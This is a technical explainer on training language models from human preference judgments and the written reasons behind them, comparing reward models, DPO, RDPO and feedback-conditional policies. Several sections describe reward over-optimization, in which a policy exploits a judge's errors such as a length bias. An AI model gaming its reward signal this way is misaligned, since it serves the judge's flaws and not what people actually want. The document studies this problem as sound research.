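# Training language models on human judgments with written reasons: using the explanation directly or reducing it to a score

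## Human judgments, their written reasons, and four ways to train on them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the first model to write answers that the second scores highly. Researchers call the model that writes the answers the policy. Here, a judge is any learned model that evaluates answers.

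A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. The person choosing usually had a reason, and some datasets now record it in a sentence or a paragraph, called a rationale. Most rationales are critiques, which describe the strengths and faults of one or both answers. Developers can give a model the rationale as input, train a model to write it, or reduce it to a number.

### From comparisons to a score

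In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Hired labelers picked the better of two summaries, and the team released 64,832 of these comparisons. The team took a language model and added a layer that outputs one number instead of the next word. The resulting scalar reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score r, with no explanation.

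The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.2, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person picks A. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training minimizes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all recorded choices. In the first example, this loss is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. Each update raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

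The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. This is why Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, call the meaning of a score unclear outside a comparison. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset paper from NVIDIA, trained a reward model whose scores on a standard test ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

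The formula also has no term for the reason behind a judgment. Any property of the text that helps predict the winner can raise the score, including a surface feature, such as length or tone, that only correlates with good answers. Stiennon and colleagues found a bias toward longer summaries. They had labelers make small edits to improve summaries, then checked whether the reward model scored the improved versions higher. When the edit also shortened the summary, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

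### Training the policy against the score

Once the judge exists, training can go on without asking a person about each new answer. The policy writes, the judge scores, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)].

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy in training and π₀ the policy before training. The penalty grows as π gives its answers higher probability than π₀ does. This keeps the answers close to the kind of text the judge learned to score.

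Many recent experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model being trained produces several outputs for one prompt, and each output's reward counts only relative to the others in its group. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For example, if four answers earn 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, the mean is 0.8 and the relative rewards are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the two answers above the mean more likely and the two below it less likely. GRPO works well with Bradley-Terry scores because subtracting the mean removes their arbitrary zero point.

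GRPO can also train judges, provided they write text. A generative judge writes a critique before giving its verdict or score. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a later NVIDIA paper, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained one by sampling eight evaluations per prompt and rewarding those whose scores came closest to the human scores. Apart from a penalty for bad formatting, the reward did not depend on the critique. This is close to outcome-only training, which rewards a judge solely for matching the human verdict.

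A scalar reward model needs about as much computation per answer as generating a single token (a word or part of one), while writing a critique can take hundreds of tokens. On the full dataset, the generative judge took 3,264 node-hours to train (a node is a machine with eight graphics processors), against 30 for the scalar one. The team considered the generative judge much less practical for training a policy, which requires a new score for every answer the policy generates.

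Either kind of judge is an imperfect copy of human opinion, and a policy trained against it for long enough will learn to exploit its errors. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early reward model to varying degrees and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries, but with harder training the reward model's predictions kept rising while the labelers' approval fell, until the two were anti-correlated. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines this over-optimization as a regime in which a higher learned reward strictly means a lower true reward.

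Human labels are too costly for mapping the whole curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) therefore let a fixed "gold" reward model play the part of the human, trained other reward models on its labels, and tracked the gold score as optimization went on. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The constants α and β depend on the size of the learned reward model and the amount of data behind it. (This β is unrelated to the penalty weight above.) Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and past that distance further training makes answers worse. The gold judge is itself only a model, so the formula describes one model drifting away from another. The rise and fall does match what Stiennon and colleagues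 saw with people.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Smaller models in that study relied more on simple features such as length.

### A broken word limit

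Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of at most 60 words. Replies A and B are both accurate, but A is 90 words long and B is 50. An annotator picks B "because A breaks the limit".

A scalar reward model learns from this only that B beat A. Both "obey the stated limit" and "shorter is better" predict that outcome. The two rules give different results when a prompt sets no limit, because a judge using the second rule would still mark down a 90-word reply. This comparison alone can't distinguish the rules, though enough varied comparisons could, even without a rationale.

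The example is invented, but real data contain the same ambiguity. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* and its successor, HelpSteer3, were instructed to prefer the shorter answer when two answers were otherwise tied. Some labels in those datasets therefore do mean "shorter is better", and they look the same as labels given for other reasons. HelpSteer3 also contains a case similar to the invented one. Wang, Liu and colleagues reproduce a request for advertisements with a "count limit 100", where the annotator faulted the losing reply for running over 100 characters. The annotator also listed two other faults in that reply and one in the winner, which left out something the user had asked for, but the label records none of these reasons.

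There are four places to put the annotator's sentence.

The explanation can go into the policy's context. The policy receives the prompt, reply A and the remark that A breaks the limit, and writes a new reply. This is called conditioning on an explanation, because the output depends on explanatory text in the input. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system, in which one model drafts an answer, a second writes feedback and a third edits the draft using that feedback. Ordinary users do not supply critiques with their questions, so either another model has to write them or the policy has to learn to work without them. Distillation takes the second approach by training the policy to produce, without feedback, what it wrote when it had feedback.

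The explanation can go into the judge's context. A judge that reads "A breaks the limit" next to the two replies can base its score on the limit instead of the length. But the judge then needs an explanation for every new answer it scores, and in practice a model has to write it. The explanation can also give away the verdict, a problem called label leakage. If it reads "B is better because A breaks the limit", the judge can copy the first three words and ignore the replies.

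A model can learn to write the annotator's sentence. It is given the prompt and both replies, and it learns to predict the human rationale and then the verdict, token by token. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a generative judge this way and called it a pairwise justifier. The standard loss for this kind of imitation weights every token equally, so the annotator's stock phrases count as much, token for token, as the mention of the 60 words.

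The written reason can also be reduced to a score. A checker might compare a judge's critique with the annotator's rationale and award a point if the critique mentions the broken word limit, but none if it only praises B for being brief. This is a process reward, which scores the quality of the critique separately from the reward for the verdict. The rationale could also supply a yes-or-no test for the policy's own answers, such as whether each is 60 words or fewer. Scores are attractive because they are easy to maximize, but any score that training maximizes is open to over-optimization.

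Real systems mix these uses. A judge trained to write critiques generally still outputs a final score, and the policy trains on that score.

### The people who write the reasons

Most of this training needs many rationales, but few public datasets include ones written by people. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues described theirs, first released in October 2024, as, to their knowledge, the first open general-domain preference dataset with human-written justifications. In 2025 the same group released two more collections that share their prompts and answers.

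| | HelpSteer2-Preference | HelpSteer3-Preference | HelpSteer3 feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the annotator explains | a choice between two replies | a choice between two replies | how helpful one reply is |
| Size | 9,125 pairs, 7,118 with a clear winner | 40,476 pairs, ties included | 81,642 replies |
| Length requested | free-form | 10–50 words | 50–250 words |
| Average length | 483 characters | 215 characters | 438 characters |
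| Annotators | recruited by Scale AI | over 6,400, from 77 countries or regions | over 7,000, from more than 80 countries |
| Annotators per item | usually 3–5 | 3–5 | 3–5 |

The contractors Scale AI and Translated recruited the annotators for the 2025 collections. Science questions went to annotators with relevant degrees, programming questions to people with software experience, and questions in other languages to fluent speakers. Wang, Zeng and colleagues let annotators check facts with a search engine but prohibited them from using language models. The rule matters because a rationale copied from a chatbot would not give the annotator's own reasons.

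The main quality check was agreement between annotators. In all three collections, the team kept the three annotations of each item that were closest together and dropped the item if even those were far apart. For HelpSteer2-Preference, this raised Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, from 0.489 to 0.843, and removing ties raised it to 0.878. HelpSteer3-Preference reached 0.890. These higher figures cover only the annotations that were kept. Discarding outliers raises agreement whatever the cause of the disagreement, so 0.489 is the better guide to how far people agreed on the strength and direction of a preference. The filtering also removed the outliers' written reasons, both the mistaken ones and any that were merely unpopular.

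The rationales are also quite uniform. About 92% of those in *HelpSteer2-Preference* stated the verdict outright, mostly in the first sentence, and the paper excluded the rest because they were hard to parse automatically. *HelpSteer3-Preference* required the verdict in the first sentence. This is convenient for training a judge to write rationales, but awkward when the judge is supposed to read a rationale without being told the verdict.

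A language model classified the HelpSteer2-Preference rationales by content and found that 61.4% mentioned correctness or completeness, 23.6% mentioned length, and only 5.9% mentioned aspects of style such as friendliness or persuasiveness. The researchers took the low figure for style as a sign that their instructions to focus on substance had worked. It may equally mean that annotators who knew they should ignore style did not write down that it had swayed them.

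Human-written rationales are scarce largely because they are expensive. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of labeler hours to collect comparisons without explanations, and they left written explanations for future work. Language models produce rationales far more cheaply. In UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset, GPT-4 rated four answers to each of 64,000 prompts on four qualities and gave a short rationale with each rating. That is about a million rationales, while HelpSteer2-Preference has 24,698 written by humans. Many experiments on rationales therefore use ones written by a strong language model.

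The substitution has known defects. Wang, Zeng and colleagues note that GPT-4 picked the better answer in only 86.0% of the pairs in RewardBench, a common test of judges, and that it tends to favor its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it. Wang, Liu and colleagues accept that machine-made preferences save money but warn that the reasoning behind them may not match how people judge. They also argue that collecting human reasons is less extravagant than it seems, because annotators who have to explain themselves are more careful and give better labels. For the word-limit pair, a model that saw only the two replies and the label could write "B is more concise", which would be true but would teach the wrong rule.

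## What a rationale adds to a preference label

In the word-limit example, the label records only that reply B won, while the annotator's sentence states which rule reply A broke. RDPO, a 2024 training method, adds such rationales to preference data. Its developers tried to quantify the value of a rationale, wrote a loss function that uses it, and tested the loss on models with seven and eight billion parameters.

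### How well the reason predicts the verdict

Let S stand for the prompt and the two answers, and Z for the annotator's choice (1 if the first answer won, 0 if the second did). R stands for the rationale, but the RDPO theory uses only one fact about it: R is 1 if the rationale supports the first answer and 0 if it supports the second. The theory then measures the conditional mutual information

I(Z;R|S) = H(Z|S) − H(Z|R,S).

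H is entropy, which measures uncertainty about an outcome in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. H(Z|S) is a reader's uncertainty about the choice after seeing the prompt and both answers, and H(Z|R,S) is the uncertainty that remains after the reader also sees the rationale.

If the prompt and answers alone give the first answer a 70% chance of winning, 0.88 bits of uncertainty remain. The value of the rationale then depends on how often it supports the answer the annotator chose.

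| Regime | Rationale supports the annotator's choice | Chance the first answer won, if the rationale supports it | Same chance, if the rationale supports the second answer | I(Z;R\|S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 50% of the time | 70% | 70% | 0 bits |
| Moderately informative | 80% | 90% | 37% | 0.24 bits |
| Maximally informative | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.88 bits |

A rationale adds less information when the answers already make the winner obvious. If the first answer had a 95% chance of winning, even a perfectly reliable rationale would add only 0.29 bits. The RDPO team concludes that rationales help most where a judge trained on the answers alone would be overconfident. Such a judge might give a 90% chance to an answer that only 70% of annotators prefer.

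This measure, I(Z;R|S), captures only which response a rationale supports. "B is shorter" and "A breaks the limit" both support B, so they get the same value, although only one names the right rule. "B is better" also gets that value without giving a reason. Because the training data already include the label, a learner needs what the rationale contains beyond it, which the measure leaves out.

*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) measures how much a rationale adds beyond restating the answer. It compares each rationale with a vacuous one, a sentence that only joins the question to its answer, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One language model predicts the answer from the vacuous sentence alone, and a second predicts it from that sentence plus the rationale. The score is the rise in the answer's log-probability from the first model to the second.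 If the probability goes from 0.5 to 0.8, the score is about 0.47. A rationale that adds nothing scores zero, and one that points to a different answer scores below zero.

On a set of commonsense questions with human-written explanations, REV gave the vacuous sentences low scores, while two older measures, which check only whether a rationale helps to predict the label, gave them high ones. REV does have a theoretical weakness. The vacuous sentence contains the answer, so a perfect model could predict the label from it alone, and no rationale could score above zero, but REV works because the models used to compute it are imperfect.

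### A loss for preferences

RDPO builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the penalized reward that Stiennon and colleagues maximized. For any reward r, the policy that best meets this goal is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / C(x).

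Each answer's original probability grows or shrinks with its reward, and C(x) makes the results sum to 1. Computing C(x) would mean adding up every possible answer to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues avoid this by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log C(x).

C(x) is the same for two answers to one prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. Putting the policy in training, π, in place of π* gives the loss

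L_DPO = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π₀(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π₀(y_l|x)]),

where y_w is the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one. The policy's own probabilities now do the work of the reward model. Before training, π equals π₀ and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer while halving that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63.

Each DPO update pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected one down, and pushes harder on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting. In their tests on models with up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarizing and holding a dialogue.

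DPO leaves the word-limit pair as ambiguous as before.

### Adding the rationale to the loss

Let e be the text of the rationale, and write y_w ≻ y_l for "y_w beats y_l". By the chain rule of probability, the chance of seeing both the choice and the rationale is

P(y_w ≻ y_l, e | x) = P(y_w ≻ y_l | x) · P(e | x, y_w ≻ y_l).

Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum. DPO already supplies the first part. For the second, the policy itself has to write the rationale, given the prompt, the answers and the verdict:

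L_RDPO = L_DPO − γ log π(e | x, y_w ≻ y_l).

With γ = 1 this is the joint likelihood, and the main experiments use γ = 2. The added term is ordinary next-word training. In the word-limit case, the policy reads both replies and the verdict for B, and learns to continue with "A breaks the limit". Learning to write this sentence is meant to change how the policy answers later prompts with limits, but the algebra doesn't guarantee this, since the two terms share only the model's weights.

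The added term can also be very large. As written, it sums over tokens, so a 50-token rationale adds about 35 to the loss if the policy gives each token a probability of one half. The choice itself adds 0.69 at the start of training. Much of the 35 comes from wording, because the annotator could have made the same point in many other ways.

*PALMs* (2026), which trains a separate model for each country to predict people's preferences, avoids this problem. It uses DPO with the rationale placed before the answer, but leaves the rationale's tokens out of the loss, so the rationale serves only as context for the answer. The paper argues that several rationales are equally plausible and that training on them would overfit the model to arbitrary ones. However, the finished model must write its own rationale before answering, and neither of its two training stages directly teaches it to do so.

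### Results with machine-written reasons

The RDPO team took 12,000 training pairs and 512 test pairs from each of two datasets, Orca DPO Pairs and a two-answer version of UltraFeedback. Language models wrote all the rationales. In the main experiments, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 explained each labeled choice, and the team then trained it on its own explanations. GPT-4o judged the results.

The baseline opponent was a copy of the model trained only to imitate the chosen answers. On Orca, DPO's win rate against this baseline levelled off at about 60% with 9,000 pairs. RDPO reached that rate with 3,000 pairs and went on to pass 66%. Compared directly with a fully trained DPO model, RDPO won more than 60% of the time on both datasets, and it was already ahead, on average, with 1,000 pairs. However, each RDPO pair also needs a rationale. If people had to write the rationales, that could easily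 cost more than was saved by labelling fewer pairs.

The advantage did not always hold. For another model, Zephyr-7B-Beta, training with detailed rationales only tied with DPO (48% to 51%, depending on γ), while training with more general ones reached 55% to 58%.

Some of the gain probably comes from brevity. On the Orca test prompts, DPO's answers were more than five times as long as RDPO's, and GPT-4o was asked which answer was more "helpful, harmless, and concise". The Orca labels do not favor length, since the chosen answers average 784 characters and the rejected ones 978. But the machine-written rationales mention brevity, and one printed example lists "unnecessary details" as a fault of the losing answer. Training a policy to write such sentences may simply make its answers shorter, which GPT-4o would favor under those instructions.

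Brevity can't fully explain RDPO's advantage over DPO, because RDPO also beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, when the win rate was corrected for length. On that test, the Mistral models trained with the two methods wrote answers of nearly equal average length (1,750 and 1,759). The improvement on factual questions from TriviaQA was small, from 34.9% to 35.7% correct after training on Orca and from 31.5% to 33.1% after training on UltraFeedback.

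To test whether the content of the rationales mattered, the team shuffled them between pairs. A model trained on the shuffled set won less than 1% of comparisons with a model trained on the originals. When the team reversed the meaning of the rationales instead, the win rate was 10%. So the policy is affected by the content of the rationales it learns to write, and bad ones make it worse. Neither test shows that good rationales help because they give reasons. A natural control for that would be rationales that only restate the verdict.

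The source of the rationales makes this gap more serious. A rationale that a model generates from the answers and the label cannot contain anything about the annotator's thinking beyond what the answers and the label already reveal. In these experiments, the model being trained also wrote the rationales, so even the background knowledge in them was its own. Rationales from two other small models worked about as well. Any gains from RDPO in these experiments came from getting more out of existing labels, much as a student may learn from explaining a worked solution. The experiments do not show what a human reason would add.

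### A bound that fits a different learner

The team also offers a theorem to explain the saving in data. It concerns the generalization gap, the difference between a model's average loss on its training data and on new data. For n training examples, the bounds are

with rationales: gap ≤ √[(2s²/n) · (I(θ;Z) + δ + η)],

without rationales: gap ≤ √[(2s²/n) · (I(θ;Z) + I(θ;S|Z))].

Here θ stands for the trained weights, and s limits how widely the loss varies. I(θ;Z) is the information the weights contain about the labels, and I(θ;S|Z) is the additional information they contain about the prompts and answers, including surface features. With rationales, η and δ replace I(θ;S|Z). η is an upper limit on H(R|Z), the content of the rationale that the label does not determine. δ is an upper limit on I(θ;S|Z,R), the information the weights still contain about the prompts and answers given the label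 and the rationale. If the sum in the brackets fell from 6 to 2, a third of the data would give the same bound.

An empty rationale easily gives a small η. The label fully determines "B is better", so H(R|Z) is zero. "A breaks the limit" adds information that could teach the right rule, but that information also loosens the theorem's bound. The effect is large for real text because the proof works with the whole training set at once. If each rationale independently carries h bits beyond its label, η has to cover nh bits. The n then cancels, and this part of the bound stops shrinking as data accumulate.

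A rationale R that only repeats Z does not by itself reduce the bound. In that case I(θ;S|Z,R) equals I(θ;S|Z), and the two bounds are the same unless the rationale changes what the model learns from the answers. The claimed reduction therefore depends on δ being small, which the theorem assumes.

In the appendix, the team defends this assumption by arguing that the rationale R nearly suffices to predict the preference Z, so the model needs little from the prompt and answers S. That would make sense for a judge that reads the rationale before giving a verdict, but RDPO's preference term predicts the choice from the prompt and answers alone, and its rationale term predicts the rationale with the verdict already given. A policy can also hardly learn to ignore prompts and answers, since its job is to write answers to prompts. The team calls the defense partial and leaves a full justification,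 which would depend on the training algorithm, for later.

The chain rule also allows the rationale to come first and the choice second. That order fits the team's argument much better, and *PALMs* uses a similar one. Putting the rationale first also risks label leakage.

So the theorem does not explain RDPO's results. Even if its assumptions hold, it compares two upper limits on the gap, and a smaller upper limit does not prove that the gap itself is smaller.

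### Learning to write reasons, and learning from human ones

An experiment with game-playing agents gives better support for the loss. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) placed agents in simulated rooms and rewarded them for picking the odd object out. During training, the right object differed from the others in color, shape and texture at once, so a rule based on any of the three earned full reward. The word-limit pair has the same kind of ambiguity. Agents trained on reward alone mostly learned to choose by color.

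Other agents also had to predict a simulator-generated sentence that mentioned only one of the features. In the test rooms, each feature singled out a different object. More than 85% of the time, these agents followed the feature they had learned to explain, even though the reward had never favored it. Lampinen and colleagues report that predicting explanations worked better than receiving them as input, and the agents needed no explanations at test time.

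This result counts against using I(Z;R|S) to measure a rationale's value. In the training rooms, the scene alone was enough to identify the right object, so the explanation added no information about the correct choice, but it still determined which rule the agents learned. However, the simulator's explanations were always correct and always named the same feature, while annotators are much less consistent.

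Older work with explanations written by people had mostly disappointing results. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) reviewed earlier work that trained language models to write such explanations and found no case in which this had improved accuracy on the underlying task. They instead retrieved relevant past explanations and gave them to the model as input. This raised accuracy from below 65% to above 95% on an artificial task but brought no improvement on three existing datasets. One possible reason they give is that a large model already has, or can infer, the information in the explanation.

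Other researchers asked annotators to highlight the words that justified a label. They usually trained the model on the ordinary loss for the label plus a weighted penalty for missing the highlights, the same design as RDPO's. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, call the gains from this idea "elusive in practice" and attribute the problem to the uneven quality of the highlights. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension test, a model answered 68% of questions correctly from the full passage and 74% from the highlighted sentences alone. But it got about a quarter of the questions wrong from the highlights, and it answered 27% of those correctly from the full passage. Carton and colleagues changed the loss to put more weight on finding the useful words and to skip unhelpful rationales. Accuracy rose by 3% on MultiRC and by 0.4% on E-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows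 from another. RDPO's loss does not distinguish between good and bad rationales.

A recent robotics experiment uses human reasons together with human preferences. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 human comparisons of paths taken by a simulated off-road robot. Annotators picked the better path and ticked reasons from a fixed list, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". Ticked reasons avoid the problem of arbitrary wording. The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the reasons from the same internal representation, with the loss

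L = L_pref + 0.2 · L_reason + 0.001 · L_reg.

L_pref is the Bradley-Terry loss, and L_reason penalizes wrong predictions of the ticked reasons. L_reg is a regularizer that keeps rewards small and smooth over time and uses no human information. The team trained reward models with and without the last two terms, then trained the robot on a mix of the task's own reward and the learned one. Success means reaching the goal without a collision. The preference columns show how often three annotators chose the resulting paths without knowing which method produced them.

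| Reward model's loss | Success, learned reward weighted 0.1 | Preferred, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Preferred, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Preferences and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Preferences and regularizer | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons to preferences helped at both weights, and the annotators noticed the difference. But the regularizer alone did better than reasons alone in all four columns. With the regularizer in place, adding reasons raised success at the lower weight and reduced it at the higher one. A reward model trained on only 315 comparisons can easily fit noise, and any extra task may reduce this overfitting. Training on shuffled reasons would show how much of the benefit came from which reasons the annotators ticked.

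## Training a policy to answer under stated feedback

RDPO trains the policy to write the rationale. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead give the rationale to the policy as input, a method called the feedback-conditional policy. During training, the policy sees a prompt and a critique of an answer, and learns to reproduce that answer. To get a good answer later, a user replaces the critique with praise, such as "accurate and within the word limit", and the policy writes the kind of answer that earned such praise in training.

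### Three complaints about scores

Luo and colleagues object that a score loses information. In their example, an answer critiqued as "redundant but correct" and one critiqued as compact but full of typos might both get a reward of 0.8. That number alone doesn't show whether the policy should cut repetition or fix spelling. The loss seems especially wasteful with a generative judge, which writes a critique that training usually discards, keeping only the score.

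Their second complaint is that users give ambiguous feedback, such as "I'm so happy" or "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", and any score assigned to it is somewhat arbitrary.

Scores also run on different scales in different tasks. Answers to simple math problems earn praise more easily than answers to hard programming tasks, so a policy that trains on both receives uneven rewards. This third complaint has less force against GRPO. It standardizes rewards within each prompt's group of answers, so multiplying every score in one task by ten would have no effect.

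### "Good" and "Bad" as input

Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) had already put the verdict into the input in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*. They turned human comparisons into sequences: the prompt, the word "Bad", the losing answer, the word "Good", and the winning answer. They trained the model to predict the answers but not the feedback words. At test time, the user's prompt ended with "Good". Because the two answers in a pair are often nearly the same, a model could do well on the second by copying the first. To discourage this, they hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens at random.

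Seventy-five hired labelers compared Chain of Hindsight with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They preferred Chain of Hindsight's summaries 45.3% to 30.8%, with the rest ties, and its dialogue answers 36.9% to 23.4%. Chain of Hindsight also beat a simpler method that puts a feedback label in front of a single answer (42.3% to 29.6% on summaries), so training on a bad answer next to a good one probably helped. On small models, Chain of Hindsight did slightly worse than plain imitation of good answers.

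Liu and colleagues used no human-written reasons. They filled templates from the ratings, with phrases such as "a good summary" and "a worse summary". When they dropped these phrases and kept only the binary feedback, labelers called 74.3% of comparisons between the two versions a tie. The richer wording therefore contributed little to the advantage over reinforcement learning.

Words can help even when they carry no more information than a score. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) sorted a policy's summaries into five bands by reward-model score and labeled the bands in words, from "Horrible" to "Excellent". They trained the policy with the label in front of the prompt, sampled new summaries under "Excellent", labeled those, and repeated the cycle. An earlier method, Quark, marks the bands with new tokens that initially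 have no meaning to the model. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, Quark's summaries beat those from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, 36% of the time, while summaries from the policy trained with words beat PPO's 50% of the time. Both methods had used 19,000 training prompts, compared with 116,000 for PPO. The model had presumably already learned that "Excellent" is better than "Good", but had to learn the order of Quark's tokens during training.

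Longer feedback failed in the same study. When GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote unrestricted critiques, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's only 51% of the time.

### Deriving the feedback-conditional policy

Luo and colleagues state the idea in terms of probability and extend it to free text. As before, π₀ is the starting policy. Let p(c|x, y) be the chance that a person or a judge responds to answer y with comment c. By Bayes' rule, an answer that received comment c is answer y with probability

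P(y|x, c) = π₀(y|x) · p(c|x, y) / P(c|x),

where P(c|x) is the overall chance of seeing comment c on this prompt. This distribution is the target. It multiplies each answer's original probability by its chance of earning the comment and rescales the results to sum to 1.

In an invented example with the 60-word limit, the user wants an answer that would receive the comment "accurate and within the limit", and the starting policy can give three answers.

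| Answer | Original probability | Chance of earning the comment | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, 90 words | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.18 |
| Partly wrong, 55 words | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.32 |
| Accurate, 50 words | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.51 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.079, gives the last column (which adds up to 1.01 because of rounding). The probability of the best answer rises from 5% to about 50%, and the chance that the policy's answer earns the comment rises from 7.9% to 44%.

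A model can't sample from this target directly, because p(c|x, y) applies to a finished answer and can't be used to choose the next word. With human feedback, p(c|x, y) is also unknown, because a person can supply a comment but not the probability of having written it.

The choice of KL divergence gets around this. Reinforcement learning in effect minimizes KL(π‖P), the reverse KL, which averages over the policy's own answers and needs the value of log p(c|x, y) for each one. Luo and colleagues minimize the forward KL, which averages over the target's answers:

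KL(P‖π) = E_P[log P(y|x, c)] − E_P[log π(y|x, c)].

Here E_P is the average over answers drawn from P. The first term doesn't depend on the policy π, so training only has to make the second average as large as possible. It must do so for all the comments that occur, weighted by P(c|x). Since P(c|x) · P(y|x, c) = π₀(y|x) · p(c|x, y), the goal becomes

maximize E[log π(y|x, c)], with y drawn from π₀(y|x) and c from p(c|x, y).

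The starting policy answers a prompt, and someone comments on the answer. The training example puts the comment first, between special markers, followed by the prompt and the answer. The policy then learns to predict the answer from the comment and the prompt by ordinary next-word training (maximum likelihood), with no score in the loss.

The loss covers only the answer, so the policy doesn't have to learn the annotator's phrasing, which RDPO requires. Bad answers also stay in the data, and the policy learns to produce them when conditioned on negative comments.

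Luo and colleagues hope that the policy will also recombine comments. An image generator trained on captions about bananas and captions about surfing can draw a banana on a surfboard. Similarly, a policy trained on "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" might produce an answer that is both correct and compact, even if such answers were rare in the data.

### The reward implied by conditioning

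Despite the paper's title, its target maximizes a scalar. Write c⁺ for the praise the user asks for. Rafailov and colleagues' formula for the best policy under a penalized reward was π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), rescaled. With β = 1 and r(x, y) = log p(c⁺|x, y), the exponential and the logarithm cancel, which leaves π₀(y|x) · p(c⁺|x, y). So P(y|x, c⁺) is the policy that maximizes

E[log p(c⁺|x, y)] − KL(π‖π₀).

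Luo and colleagues derive this equivalence themselves. In the word-limit example, the implied rewards for the three answers are −3.91, −2.30 and −0.22.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the starting model as a prior and exp(r/β) as evidence that updates it. It also separates the choice of target distribution from the choice of how to approximate it. Conditioning on praise mainly changes the method of approximation, since its target distribution has the same form as in penalized reinforcement learning.

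The complaint about lost information still holds, because each comment defines its own reward. "Redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" correspond to different functions of the answer, and the policy learns both. The user reduces the feedback to a single reward after training, by choosing the praise.

If the comments report only whether an answer is right, and are always accurate, the target distribution is π₀ restricted to right answers. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples answers from the model, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest, has the same target. Conditioning therefore has no theoretical advantage over filtering in this case.

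### Sampling under praise

So far the policy has learned only from the starting model's answers. Luo and colleagues add an online stage, in which the policy answers new prompts with praise included in its input. The judge writes a new comment on each answer, and the policy trains on the answer with that comment in place of the praise. If the input includes "within the limit" but the policy writes 90 words, the judge can comment that the answer is too long, and the policy learns to associate the answer with that complaint.

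Repetition strengthens the implied reward. If every round fits its target exactly and the user always asks for the same praise, each round multiplies an answer's probability by p(c⁺|x, y) once more. In the word-limit example, one online round would move the three probabilities to about 0.01, 0.07 and 0.92. After k multiplications in total, the policy maximizes the same reward with the penalty weight β cut to 1/k, so the protection against over-optimization weakens with every round.

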